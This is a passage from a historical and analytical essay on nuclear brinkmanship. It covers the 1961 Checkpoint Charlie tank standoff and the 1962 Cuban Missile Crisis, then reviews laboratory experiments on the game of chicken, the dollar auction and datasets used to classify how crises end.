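American nuclear superiority did not make war acceptable either. According to an article on the website Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet rocket forces could at most have fired once at four American cities, but that would still have been a catastrophe, and West European cities were far easier to reach. The speech also did not make Khrushchev give way in every confrontation, since he sent tanks to the border less than a week later. It publicly exposed a weakness he needed to repair, which may have contributed to his decision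 to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

### The tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

Since 1945 American officials had driven into East Berlin without showing papers. Showing them to East German guards would have implied that East Germany was a real state. General Lucius Clay, who had led the airlift of 1948–49 and was now Kennedy's representative in the city, wanted to force the Soviets to take visible responsibility for the border. He was convinced they would not fight over it. His soldiers practised tearing down a replica of the Wall. Soviet intelligence learned of the exercise before General Bruce Clarke, who commanded the American army in Europe, found out and stopped it.

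On 22 October East German police stopped Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in West Berlin, on his way to the opera. Armed American soldiers escorted him through. After further refusals, ten American tanks drove up to the crossing, known as Checkpoint Charlie, on 25 October. That evening some thirty Soviet tanks moved into the area. The next day Clay asked Rusk about a raid into East Berlin, "tearing down parts of the Wall as we return". Rusk turned him down, saying that access to East Berlin was not a vital interest.

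On the afternoon of 27 October, the American tanks were returning to base when Soviet tanks appeared at the border. The Globalist's *Berlin 1961* describes a military policeman chasing the American column through rush-hour traffic with his siren on, and a tank captain shouting "Whoopee!" as he ordered the column to turn round. Soon ten tanks on each side faced each other with loaded guns, less than a hundred yards apart.

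The Soviets thought the Americans meant to break through the Wall. The National Security Archive calls this a mistake, and Kennedy had authorised only two or three tanks to knock down a barrier and then withdraw. But the mistake was reasonable, because an American general had built a replica of the Wall and had just proposed something very similar to a breakthrough.

Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, arranged the retreat through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington. At about 10.30 the next morning the Soviet tanks began to leave, and the American tanks followed about half an hour later.

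There is little evidence of what the two men agreed. Robert Kennedy did not record the details, according to an article that Kempe wrote for Reuters and the Atlantic Council, and Trauschweizer relies on later recollections. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to the president, remembered a message that the president would like the Soviet tanks out within 24 hours. The historian Raymond Garthoff told the National Security Archive in an interview that the Americans had offered to withdraw their tanks if Khrushchev withdrew his first. Garthoff says the channel was a month old, while Kempe says it was six months old. In his memoirs, Khrushchev mentions no deal and says only that he was confident the Americans would follow if he pulled back. The Soviet tanks did leave first, which is consistent with both his account and Garthoff's.

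Garthoff says Americans at the time thought they had made the Soviets back down, and that the East Germans returned to the old procedure at the crossing. Trauschweizer, citing a State Department telegram of 30 October, says instead that Washington settled for making Soviet officials show their papers too. Kempe adds that the armed escorts stopped. Clay had shown that the Soviets controlled the East German guards, but his government gave up most of the practice he had set out to defend.

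Most historians have attributed the episode to Clay's recklessness. Trauschweizer argues that Kennedy backed him, noting that on 14 October the White House discussed using tanks, and that it approved a milder version of Clay's plan. If so, the episode was deliberate brinkmanship, at least until the Soviet tanks arrived.

### Compromise, capitulation or stalemate?

Khrushchev got neither the treaty nor the Western withdrawal. In Lunák's reading, he expected Kennedy to give in, met a firm response and settled for stopping the refugees. Garthoff agrees that the Wall met only the minimum Soviet needs. Kempe instead emphasises Kennedy's weakness in accepting the Wall. Clay, who resigned as Kennedy's consultant in September 1962, thought conciliation could only end in disaster.

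Kempe's critics doubt that greater firmness would have worked. A reviewer in Columbia Magazine finds no evidence that Khrushchev would have backed down if the Americans had tried to demolish the Wall. A writer in The Daily Beast argues that Moscow would have fought to keep East Germany, noting that it had sent troops to crush uprisings there in 1953 and in Hungary in 1956. Nobody can test this, but the critics have the better case, because an open border threatened East Germany's survival and Kennedy had never promised to fight to keep it open.

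The ending is best described as a stalemate, although the Wall made it much safer than the stalemate before it. Neither side capitulated. The outcome was closer to a compromise, because the Soviets accepted a Western garrison and the West accepted a closed border, though each disliked what it accepted. But they made no agreement about this, and the status of West Berlin stayed in dispute until the four powers signed one in 1971.

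### What a slow crisis allowed

Khrushchev's lapsed deadlines are weaker evidence of bluffing than they seem. In 1959 he got a conference, a visit to the United States and the prospect of a summit, and in 1961 he got the Wall. He may have postponed his threats because he was getting something for them, which would look much the same as never having meant to carry them out. The first lapse did not ruin his credibility either. Clay thought he would not fight, but Kennedy's advisers took the second ultimatum very seriously. They had good reason to, because the Soviets could close the roads to West Berlin as easily in 1961 as in 1958, and the flight of East Germans had given them a stronger motive.

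The delay also gave both governments time to find steps short of war. In April 1959 NATO set up a staff called Live Oak to plan for a blockade, as the Allied Museum's *The Second Berlin Crisis 1958 to 1962* records. By 20 October 1961 Kennedy had a sequence in mind for reopening the routes: first a platoon, then an embargo and harassment at sea, then attacks by whole divisions, and only after that a selective use of nuclear weapons. He admitted that this might still end in general nuclear war. Khrushchev used the time to give up a demand he could not win and build a wall on his own side of the line instead.

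But a long crisis also leaves more time for accidents. If each week of friction had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war, three years of it would have carried about a 14 percent chance. Much of that friction was handled by young soldiers and policemen on roads and at checkpoints, where a small dispute could bring up tanks within hours. The friction continued into February 1962, when the Soviets announced temporary closures of the air corridors for military exercises. Clay wanted fighters to escort the airliners. Washington refused, and the two sides eventually agreed to keep the corridors open above 10,000 feet.

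## The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962

Khrushchev decided in May 1962 to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly, less than seven months after the tanks left Checkpoint Charlie. The United States still led the Soviet Union in missiles. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures on 16 October. He demanded on 22 October that the missiles leave, and Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove them. In public, Khrushchev got only a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy had also agreed to take American nuclear missiles out of Turkey, but his officials hid this for more than 25 years.

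### Missiles under palm trees

Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the Brink*, use Soviet party and military records, some of which the Russian defence ministry declassified in May 2022. They find that Khrushchev saw the Bay of Pigs landing as a trial run for a larger invasion. Losing Cuba would have humiliated him and helped China challenge his leadership of the communist movement. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and he expected Kennedy to put up with Soviet missiles nearby, as he himself had put up with American ones.

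The plan of 24 May called for 60 missiles and about 44,000 troops. It depended on keeping the missiles secret until they were ready, because Kennedy would then have had to choose between accepting them and attacking them. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces but knew little about missiles, visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles.

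In July Igor Statsenko, the general in charge of the missile division, flew over the sites. The palms that were supposed to hide the missiles stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. When a Soviet adviser tried to raise the same problem at a meeting with Khrushchev in June, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, kicked him under the table. The commander in Cuba, Issa Pliev, twice asked to move some of the missiles to better sites, and Moscow refused. The camouflage nets were also the wrong green for Cuba.

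Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow's *Essence of Decision* argued that Soviet units failed to hide the missiles because their standard procedures did not require camouflage. The new records are strong evidence against this explanation, because they show that officers saw the problem and proposed other sites. The Wilson Center, which has published more than 30 of the documents in English, also finds that requests for equipment suited to the tropics went unanswered until August.

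The CIA also made a mistake. In late August it noticed anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba and concluded that they were for conventional defence, although its director, John McCone, suspected otherwise. Storm clouds then prevented aerial photography for weeks.

### Quarantine instead of an air strike

Many of Kennedy's advisers, a group known as ExComm, wanted an all-out air attack on the missile bases. They had a good argument, because a blockade could stop new missiles but could not remove those already in Cuba. However, nobody could promise Kennedy that bombing would destroy every missile, and it would have killed Soviet soldiers. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to withdraw the missiles before anyone fired.

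The crisis was also brinkmanship, because neither leader could be sure what would happen when American sailors tried to board a Soviet ship. Soviet merchant ships sailing to Cuba carried heavy machine guns, and secret instructions allowed the troops aboard to fire if anyone was about to board and required them to sink the ship if it was about to be captured.

Khrushchev raged about "outright piracy", but he also ordered the ships carrying missiles to stop or turn back. When reports of this reached ExComm on 24 October, the day the quarantine took effect, Dean Rusk remarked that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had just blinked, although the nearest missile carrier had turned round the day before and was hundreds of miles away. The navy let a Soviet tanker through on 25 October, and the next day its sailors boarded a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter without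 a fight.

The first eight missile launchers in Cuba were operational on 20 October, and all 24 were by the night of the 27th. But their warheads were stored between 70 and 300 miles away, and fitting them would at first have taken 14 to 24 hours. Kennedy did not know this. Radchenko and Zubok argue that knowing it would have strengthened the case for an air strike, so his ignorance probably made him more careful.

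On 24 October the American bomber and missile command moved to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below readiness for imminent nuclear war. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the alert with making Khrushchev fear an attack on the Soviet Union itself and softening his position. On 25 October he dictated an offer to withdraw the missiles, which is consistent with that account. But the quarantine also began on 24 October, so the timing doesn't establish which mattered more.

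### Khrushchev's two letters

Khrushchev's first letter reached Kennedy on the evening of 26 October. It privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States lifted the quarantine and promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, Kennedy and his advisers were about to discuss the offer when his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen handed him a news report, according to the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*. Khrushchev now also wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He had made the demand over Moscow radio, according to History News Network's *October 27, 1962*, so Kennedy could not quietly ignore it, and accepting it openly would have meant trading away an ally's weapons under threat.

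Kennedy thought much of the world would find the swap reasonable, but most of his advisers feared it would damage NATO. Kennedy sent Khrushchev a written reply that accepted the terms of the first letter and did not mention Turkey. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised informally that the United States would also remove the Jupiters, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba.

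The settlement had three parts:

- The Soviet Union would take its missiles home.
- The United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy attached a condition, that the United Nations verify the withdrawal, and Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the pledge never became a formal agreement.
- The United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey within a few months. Only a handful of people in Washington knew.

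Castro had no part in the bargain and was furious. Kennedy kept the quarantine until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his bombers from Cuba as well.

Khrushchev told his colleagues on 22 October that the whole operation was meant to deter an American attack on Cuba. By that measure he got something substantial, but he had a motive to describe it that way, since the missiles had just been discovered. In the end he gave up the whole deployment, while the Jupiters were already obsolete and Kennedy had earlier considered removing them. Radchenko and Zubok write that Khrushchev "capitulated", in the same sentence that lists what he received. The ending is better described as a compromise in which Khrushchev gave up more, though someone who knew only the public terms could reasonably have called it a capitulation.

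Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) complain in *Introducing ICBe* that one widely used dataset of military disputes records the Cuban Missile Crisis as a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate, which they consider too vague to be useful. They also note that the standard account of the crisis includes details that were once secret, while accounts of more recent crises rely mainly on public reporting.

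### The secret trade

Khrushchev wanted the Jupiter promise in writing. Kennedy refused, and then worked to protect the public version of events. Records republished in Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) implicate him in a political attack on Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. In December 1962 a magazine article accused Stevenson of having wanted "a Munich" because he had suggested trading American bases for the missiles in Cuba, although Kennedy had by then secretly made such a trade.

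Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had to get the Jupiter missiles removed without explaining why. Turkey's defence minister warned that removing them would damage confidence in the United States, as Burr and Nuti show in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Henry Kissinger reported that "almost everyone" in Italy's leadership believed there was a deal with Moscow that also covered the Jupiters in Italy. The air force began dismantling the missiles in both countries in April 1963, under the code names Pot Pie I and II. Air force leaders did not know about the agreement either, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

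For years, the usual account was that tough American brinkmanship had defeated Soviet aggression. Later evidence corrected this in stages. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* used newly declassified minutes to show that Kennedy had privately given "a hedged promise" to remove the Jupiter missiles later. The minutes did not show what he would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* cites, among other evidence, a letter from Rusk that was read at a conference in March 1987. Rusk wrote that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the missile swap publicly, so that he could accept it if the private approach failed. If Rusk remembered correctly a quarter of a century later, Kennedy was ready to swerve further than he had to.

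In 1989 Dobrynin disclosed the details of his meeting with Robert Kennedy. According to the National Security Archive, the surviving American officials, including Sorensen and McNamara, did not fully acknowledge the deal until then. In 2014 the Pentagon was still censoring references to the Jupiters in some historical documents.

Secrecy helped Kennedy more than Khrushchev. Congressional elections were nine days away when the crisis ended, and NATO governments were watching to see whether he would bargain with their weapons. Voters and allies saw only a Soviet withdrawal. Khrushchev could cite the concession only to the few people he told about it. Moscow cabled Dobrynin to get the Americans to use the word "agreement", and Radchenko and Zubok suspect that Khrushchev wanted the word so he could present the outcome to his inner circle as an exchange. In public he could point to the American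 pledge not to invade Cuba. His officers there still took the order to leave as a humiliation, and many needed treatment for nervous breakdowns.

Khrushchev still had good reason to keep the secret. The Jupiters remained in place for months, and Kennedy could have cancelled an unwritten promise if Moscow had boasted about it.

### What Washington did not know about Cuba

Most of ExComm's discussion of invading Cuba relied on badly mistaken beliefs about the Soviet forces there. About 42,000 Soviet military personnel were on the island, a number Kennedy "grossly underestimated," according to Library Journal's review of *Nuclear Folly*, the historian Serhii Plokhy's 2021 book. The Soviets also had short-range nuclear rockets and nuclear cruise missiles for use against ships and landing forces. Washington did not know that these tactical warheads were in Cuba, so an American invasion force might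 have landed within range of nuclear weapons without knowing it.

Soviet leaders discussed this situation through the night of 22–23 October, then ordered Pliev not to use any nuclear weapon, long-range or tactical, without instructions from Moscow. Radchenko and Zubok conclude from the records that officers in Cuba had no advance authority to launch missiles at the United States, and probably none to use the tactical weapons either. This finding makes the crisis look somewhat safer than the presence of the weapons alone suggests, but it does not show what Moscow would have ordered after an invasion, or whether a unit under attack and out of contact would have waited for orders.

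Castro was sure an invasion was coming. In a letter dated 26 October and sent early the next morning, he told Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever" (quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday*, 2010). Khrushchev understood this as a request to strike first with nuclear weapons, although Castro's wording was conditional on an invasion. "What is it—a temporary madness or the absence of brains?" Khrushchev said in a dictation on 30 October. Castro later strenuously denied proposing a nuclear strike.

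Plokhy and Unredacted both give Castro's message some weight, and it may well have hurried Khrushchev. But neither the message nor anything that went wrong on 27 October can explain why he first decided to withdraw the missiles, because he had already dictated an offer to do so on 25 October.

### 27 October

That morning, without asking Moscow, Soviet officers in Cuba ordered their crews to fire a missile at an American U-2 spy plane, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. In his report to Khrushchev, Malinovsky explained the shootdown as a way to stop the Americans photographing Soviet bases, and showed no sign of realising that it could have started a war. American listening stations had tracked the Soviet air defences as they switched on, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Shootdown of Major Anderson* (2008). Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed that if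 a U-2 was shot down, American aircraft should attack the battery responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait.

The officers who ordered the launch believed they were doing their job. They expected an invasion and did not want the plane to bring back pictures, perhaps of the nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo. The order of 22–23 October did not prevent the launch, because it covered only nuclear weapons.

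On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby got lost while flying another U-2 near the North Pole to collect air samples, and entered Soviet airspace over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters went up over Alaska to protect him. Blanton notes that each American fighter carried nuclear-tipped missiles. HistoryNet, citing Pentagon records, reports that McNamara did not learn the plane was missing until 101 minutes after it had crossed the Soviet border. He told Kennedy four minutes later. Soviet air defence maps, now declassified, tracked the flight and showed how long American planes would need to reach Soviet targets. Moscow could have mistaken the U-2 for a last reconnaissance flight before an attack. The intrusion and the nuclear-armed fighters are documented, but the records do not show that any Soviet commander was about to retaliate.

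Statsenko also ordered some warheads moved closer to the most distant missile regiment that day because he considered the delay in preparing its missiles dangerous. The move cut the preparation time to ten hours. If American intelligence had noticed the convoy, ExComm could easily have read it as preparation to fire.

### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had sailed towards Cuba at the beginning of October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive says the US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. On 27 October American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Its batteries were almost empty, and it surfaced that evening. The destroyers' logbooks record the chase, the charges and the surfacing.

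The only evidence on whether the submarine nearly fired its nuclear torpedo is later testimony. Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intercept team, gave the best-known account in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. He remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, losing his temper during the explosions and shouting that they would die but would sink all the Americans. Orlov said Savitsky then calmed down, talked to two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

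Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in 2012, in which the panic came after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew very low over the conning tower with searchlights on and guns firing, and Savitsky thought war had started. He called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the man in charge of the torpedo.

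Arkhipov spoke about it publicly only once, in a 1997 conference talk that the National Security Archive (2022) has published in translation. He confirmed the low passes, the searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells fired, but he left out his own role and avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo. Instead, he said that a captain could have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. The submarine commanders did not mention any such incident on B-59 in the report they drafted in December 1962.

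Peace News compared the accounts of Orlov and two other men on board and found that all three place the torpedo order before the submarine surfaced. Savitsky may have lost control of himself twice, or the witnesses may have misremembered a single event decades later. The documents show that American ships were harassing a submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear weapon. Savitsky probably did at least call for the torpedo, given how many of the crew remembered it. The popular claim that Arkhipov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond this evidence. Russian records of the submarine operation remain classified.

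### How likely was war?

Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one out of three and even", according to Sorensen's 1965 biography of him. Russia Matters' review of Plokhy's book repeats the figure. Later writers have mostly judged the danger without giving numbers. The lawyer Theodore Voorhees argues that there was never much danger of nuclear war, while Plokhy takes the opposite view, and The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly* treats their books as the two ends of the debate. Recent histories lean towards Plokhy. The Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes them as seeing the crisis as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe.

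The crisis happened only once, so its peaceful ending is weak evidence about how likely war was. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of war was one in three or one in a hundred. Peace had a 67 percent chance under the first estimate and a 99 percent chance under the second, so the peaceful ending should lower that person's confidence in the first estimate only from 50 percent to about 40 percent. Two historians who disagreed widely about the risk can still disagree nearly as much after considering the same outcome.

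Kennedy's figure is also ambiguous, because "war" could have meant a Soviet move against Berlin, fighting in Cuba or a nuclear exchange, with very different results. He made his estimate without knowing about the tactical weapons or the torpedoes, which would have raised it, or about Moscow's order to Pliev and how early Khrushchev had decided to offer a withdrawal, which would have lowered it.

The risk that a near miss would lead to nuclear war is also hard to estimate. For the submarine B-59 to cause one, the captain's order had to reach the torpedo crew, they had to obey it, the Americans had to answer with nuclear weapons, and the exchange had to spread. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of nuclear war was about 6 percent; at 80 percent each, it was 41 percent. Historians have no good way to choose between these estimates, because none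 of the four steps happened.

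## The first laboratory experiments, 1960–1976

From 1960, psychologists staged small conflicts in the laboratory with volunteers, mostly students. They could run these conflicts hundreds of times, unlike the Cuban crisis, which nobody could rerun to find out how often it would end in war.

### Two trucks on a one-lane road

Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known of the early experiments in 1960. Two players ran rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. As PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* describes the task, each had one truck and one destination, and earned more by delivering more goods in less time. Players could take a long detour or a short road, but part of the short road had only one lane, which the trucks approached from opposite ends. If both drove in, they met head-on and lost money until one backed out.

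In some pairs neither player had a gate, in others one player had a gate that could close the short road to the other's truck, and in the rest both players had one. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that pairs with two gates had the most trouble reaching agreement, and pairs with one gate had somewhat less. Only pairs with no gates earned as much as the game allowed.

Giving only one player a gate made agreement harder. This is the most surprising result, because a threat that only one side can make ought to settle who goes first and save both players time. Deutsch argued that people resist a threat partly to avoid looking weak, even when resisting costs them money.

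The trucking game differs somewhat from chicken. Colman (1979), in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, classes another trucking game of the period as quite different in structure from both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. If both drivers hold back from a one-lane road, nobody gets through, so a pair does best by taking turns. Losses also grow a little with every second the road is blocked, and either driver can end them by reversing. In this respect the game resembles the long dispute over access to Berlin more than it resembles two cars about to collide.

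### Brown's humiliated bargainers

Bert Brown tested the face-saving explanation in 1968. His subjects each bargained against a confederate of the experimenter, who followed a fixed plan to exploit them. An audience then told some subjects that they had looked foolish and weak and others that they had looked good, although the confederate had exploited both groups in the same way.

The humiliated subjects were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliating meant giving up money. Since the stooge had treated everyone alike, the difference came from what the audience said. Brown also found that people would give up more money to avoid embarrassment when the audience was there to judge them.

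In the payoff table, humiliation lowers S. In the earlier example with a crash at −10, cutting S from −1 to −4 raises the greatest crash risk a player should accept from 10 percent to 1/7, about 14 percent. However, Brown's subjects retaliated after someone had already exploited them, so his experiment is better evidence about revenge than about whether people refuse to swerve in the first place. Brown also took the audience's contempt as given, whereas researchers later used survey experiments to test whether the public thinks less of leaders who retreat.

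Other experimenters found that face also matters before a retreat. Deterrent threats usually worked well in the laboratory, but much less well on people with a strong need to save face, who could take a threat as a personal attack.

Rivals may expect a third party to offer a way out, as Dulles expected a conference to do over Berlin. *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) compared bargainers who expected a mediator's suggestion, one of two kinds of binding decision, or no intervention. Those with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Perhaps bargainers who expect an outsider to step in have less need to make the first concession.

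### More dangerous games

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah studied chicken itself in an experiment described in *The Game of Chicken* (1966). They used five versions of the game, with crash payoffs ranging from −3 to −40. The mixed equilibrium predicts that players will swerve more often as the crash gets worse.

Colman writes in his summary of the experiment that players cooperated more in the less dangerous games, but on the next page he concludes from the research as a whole that the worse the crash, the more players cooperate to avoid it. The second statement is probably right, because it fits the other direct comparison he describes. In 1960 Minas, Scodel and colleagues tried two chicken games that differed only in the crash payoff, and players crashed less often in the more dangerous one.

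It also produced more rounds in which exactly one player swerved. A worse crash had the opposite effect in the earlier worked example because those players held firm in at most 10 percent of encounters. When players hold firm more than half the time, holding firm slightly less often mostly turns crashes into rounds where one of them gives way. If each independently holds firm 70 percent of the time, they crash in 49 percent of rounds and exactly one swerves in 42 percent. If each holds firm 60 percent of the time, they crash in 36 percent and exactly one swerves in 48 percent.

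Players also swerved in chicken more often than they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Minas and colleagues found more rounds of joint cooperation and fewer of joint defection in both of their chicken games than in the prisoner's dilemma. Ells and Sermat got a similar result in 1968 with four different payoff tables.

The difference between the two games was clearest against an opponent who never gave way, which researchers simulated with a fixed sequence of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with an opponent who always defected than with one who always cooperated. In chicken, they swerved more against an opponent who always held firm than against one who always swerved. This supports the old advice to make one's commitment visible, at least when only one side can follow it. The support is much weaker for players who only tend to hold firm, because less extreme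 mixtures of swerving and holding firm made no significant difference in chicken.

In another chicken experiment, Sermat and Gregovich found in 1966 that players cooperated more in later rounds if the first had ended in a crash or with both swerving than if one player had exploited the other.

Rapoport and Chammah had pairs play the prisoner's dilemma for 300 rounds. Slightly more than half of the first choices were cooperative. Cooperation then fell quickly, began to recover after 50 to 150 rounds, and usually rose above half again by the end, so a short experiment would have recorded only the decline. This pattern does not transfer directly to chicken, because the choices mean different things in the two games. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between trust and suspicion, but a player in chicken can swerve without trusting the other player, and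 Colman prefers to call the choices in that game cautious and risky.

### Students playing for points

Critics of the experiments objected that the players were students, the rewards were trivial and nobody was in danger. Rapoport thought laboratory games were worth studying for their own sake and argued against applying the results to events outside the laboratory. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth replied in 1972 that research on games was interesting only if it helped explain real conflicts. She suspected that players looked irrational mainly because the situation made no sense to them, since they usually could not talk to each other.

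Colman ran a chicken experiment that is relevant to these complaints, and his thesis gives enough detail to repeat it. He put 80 students at the University of Leicester into 40 same-sex pairs, and each pair played 30 rounds. Each player got 3 if both swerved and 1 if both held firm. When only one swerved, that player got 2 and the other got 4. After each round, the players rated their satisfaction with the result.

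Ten pairs played chicken under each of four conditions. One group chose from a payoff table and played for points. Another played for real money without seeing a table. A third began with an allowance and tried to keep as much of it as possible. The last group read a story about two wholesalers who send vegetables to an island each morning, either by air or, more cautiously, by sea. Vegetables sent by air arrive early if only one firm flies them, but if both do, the airport holds the whole load until the afternoon.

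| Condition | Swerved in round 1 | Share of choices to swerve, all 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Money to win | 10 of 20 players | 52% |
| Money to keep | 12 of 18 | 43% |
| Points, from a payoff table | 10 of 20 | 36% |
| Story about wholesalers | 7 of 20 | 31% |

Colman lost the records of one pair in the group playing to keep money and used an estimate for it in his main analysis.

With these payoffs, each side holds firm half the time in the mixed equilibrium. In the first round, exactly half of the 78 players swerved. Over all 30 rounds, players swerved about 40 percent of the time, which Colman says roughly matches earlier chicken experiments. If they had chosen independently at this slightly bolder rate, they would have crashed in 36 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent in equilibrium. Swerving fell from about 42 percent of choices in the first ten rounds to 37 percent in the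 last ten, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

Players were less bold in some other chicken experiments. Cabon-Dhersin and Etchart-Vincent, in *The puzzle of cooperation in a game of chicken*, found far more cooperation than theory predicted when some of the players always cooperated. In Colman's game, a crash was only one point worse than swerving alone, so his 60 percent rate of holding firm is a poor guide to games in which a crash is a disaster.

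In this experiment, players who could win money swerved most often, but the difference was statistically reliable only in comparison with the group given the story. Unlike the points group, they also played without a payoff table, so the effect of money can't be separated from the effect of the missing table. Sermat had found no difference between points and money in an earlier chicken game. In the wider literature, mostly on the prisoner's dilemma, Colman counts four leading experiments in which rewards changed how people played and five in which they did not. Two researchers repeated one experiment after correcting flaws in its design and got the opposite result.

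Colman expected people playing to keep money to be the most careful, but they swerved less often than those playing to win it. The difference could be due to chance, though its direction is consistent with Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

The story about the wholesalers made the game more realistic and the players less cautious. Colman attributes this to people's admiration for risk-taking in business, which he thinks makes a commercial setting encourage it. If he is right, a story about two nuclear powers might have made players more cautious. He tried only one story for chicken, but the experiment is good evidence that we should not assume people in a real conflict will swerve as often as players shown only a payoff table, even if the payoffs are the same.

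Players' payoffs explained only about half of the variation in their satisfaction ratings. Some of the rest may have come from boredom or a wish to beat the other person. When Colman asked players about their partners afterwards, 21 had something rude to say, usually that the partner was selfish, greedy or stubborn. A player who mainly wants to beat the other is playing a different game from the one the experimenter designed. To check for this, Colman looked separately at the 12 pairs whose satisfaction followed their payoffs most closely, and they played much like everyone else.

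Later experiments in this period did little to answer the objection to students, and none showed how a cabinet would have played. Almost all the research on differences between men and women used American undergraduates, and even among them the results depended on the pairing and the length of the game. Rapoport and Chammah found that men cooperated about twice as often as women in same-sex pairs that played 300 rounds. The difference did not appear in short games or when men played women.

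### The dollar auction

Most chicken experiments started afresh each round, but in a real crisis, governments have often spent money and prestige before they reach the most dangerous decision. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) described a simple way to study decisions made after such spending. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

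Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes the choice facing a bidder at 95 cents whose rival has just bid a dollar. The bidder loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 if the rival then gives up. The rival can reason the same way, and the price keeps rising past the value of the prize.

Each raise can be sensible by itself. Suppose the bidder at 95 cents plans to raise once more and then stop. If the rival quits, the loss falls from 95 cents to 5 cents, and if the rival goes on, it grows to $1.05. The raise is worth making if the rival is more than 10 percent likely to quit. The calculation is the same for a bidder at $4.95 facing a bid of $5, because the money already bid is gone either way. Two people who each think the other is about to give up can therefore keep bidding for a long time. If they stop at $5.05 against $5, the auctioneer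 collects $10.05 for one dollar.

Shubik's evidence was informal. He recommended a large crowd at a party, when spirits were high and people would not start calculating until there had been at least two bids. Those conditions are ideal for getting the auction started, but they are little help in judging how often careful people would join it. He thought the auctioneer could expect to make a profit. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that in equilibrium the bids cannot bring in more than a dollar on average. Single auctions can still run far past a dollar if enough others end early. So one expensive auction does not prove the bidders were irrational, but an average above a dollar would mean they had misjudged each other.

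The same paper finds that a third bidder can leave the bidders better off. In some equilibria the lowest bidder keeps jumping ahead of the other two, and all three can expect to gain. With only two bidders, the competition can use up everything they might have won.

The auction has no sudden crash, so it shows how rivals can keep paying in a contest but not whether they would stop just before a disaster. Later researchers combined the two problems in chicken games with several stages, where the risk grows as play continues. *The long road to nowhere*, from Nottingham University Business School, describes one such game. The school's researchers designed it because ordinary chicken could not capture what had happened earlier.

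Timing also matters when trying to stop the bidding. In a later experiment on people who keep investing in the hope of a prize, some subjects were given a chart of the costs. The chart made them less likely to get trapped if they saw it before they began, but it made no difference once they had put in a large part of their money.

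## Counting how crises end: datasets from 1977 to 2025

Colman could count what 40 pairs of students did in the same game, but researchers who study governments have to count crises that differed in many ways at once, including how badly each side wanted to win.

In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing compared major crises from Fashoda in 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over a fort on the upper Nile, to the American nuclear alert during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. For each crisis they worked out how each government ranked the outcomes in the payoff table. Chicken fitted only some crises. In others both governments had prisoner's dilemma preferences, and sometimes the two governments ranked the outcomes differently.

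Snyder and Diesing named one of these mixed structures "called bluff". One government would rather yield than fight, as in chicken, but its rival would rather fight than yield. The rival does best to hold firm whatever the first government does, so the first government should yield. This game has one equilibrium, while chicken has two, and the outcome depends on whether the first government realises in time that its rival would rather fight than yield. A list of crises in which one side backed down may therefore include many in which only that side had a reason to back down.

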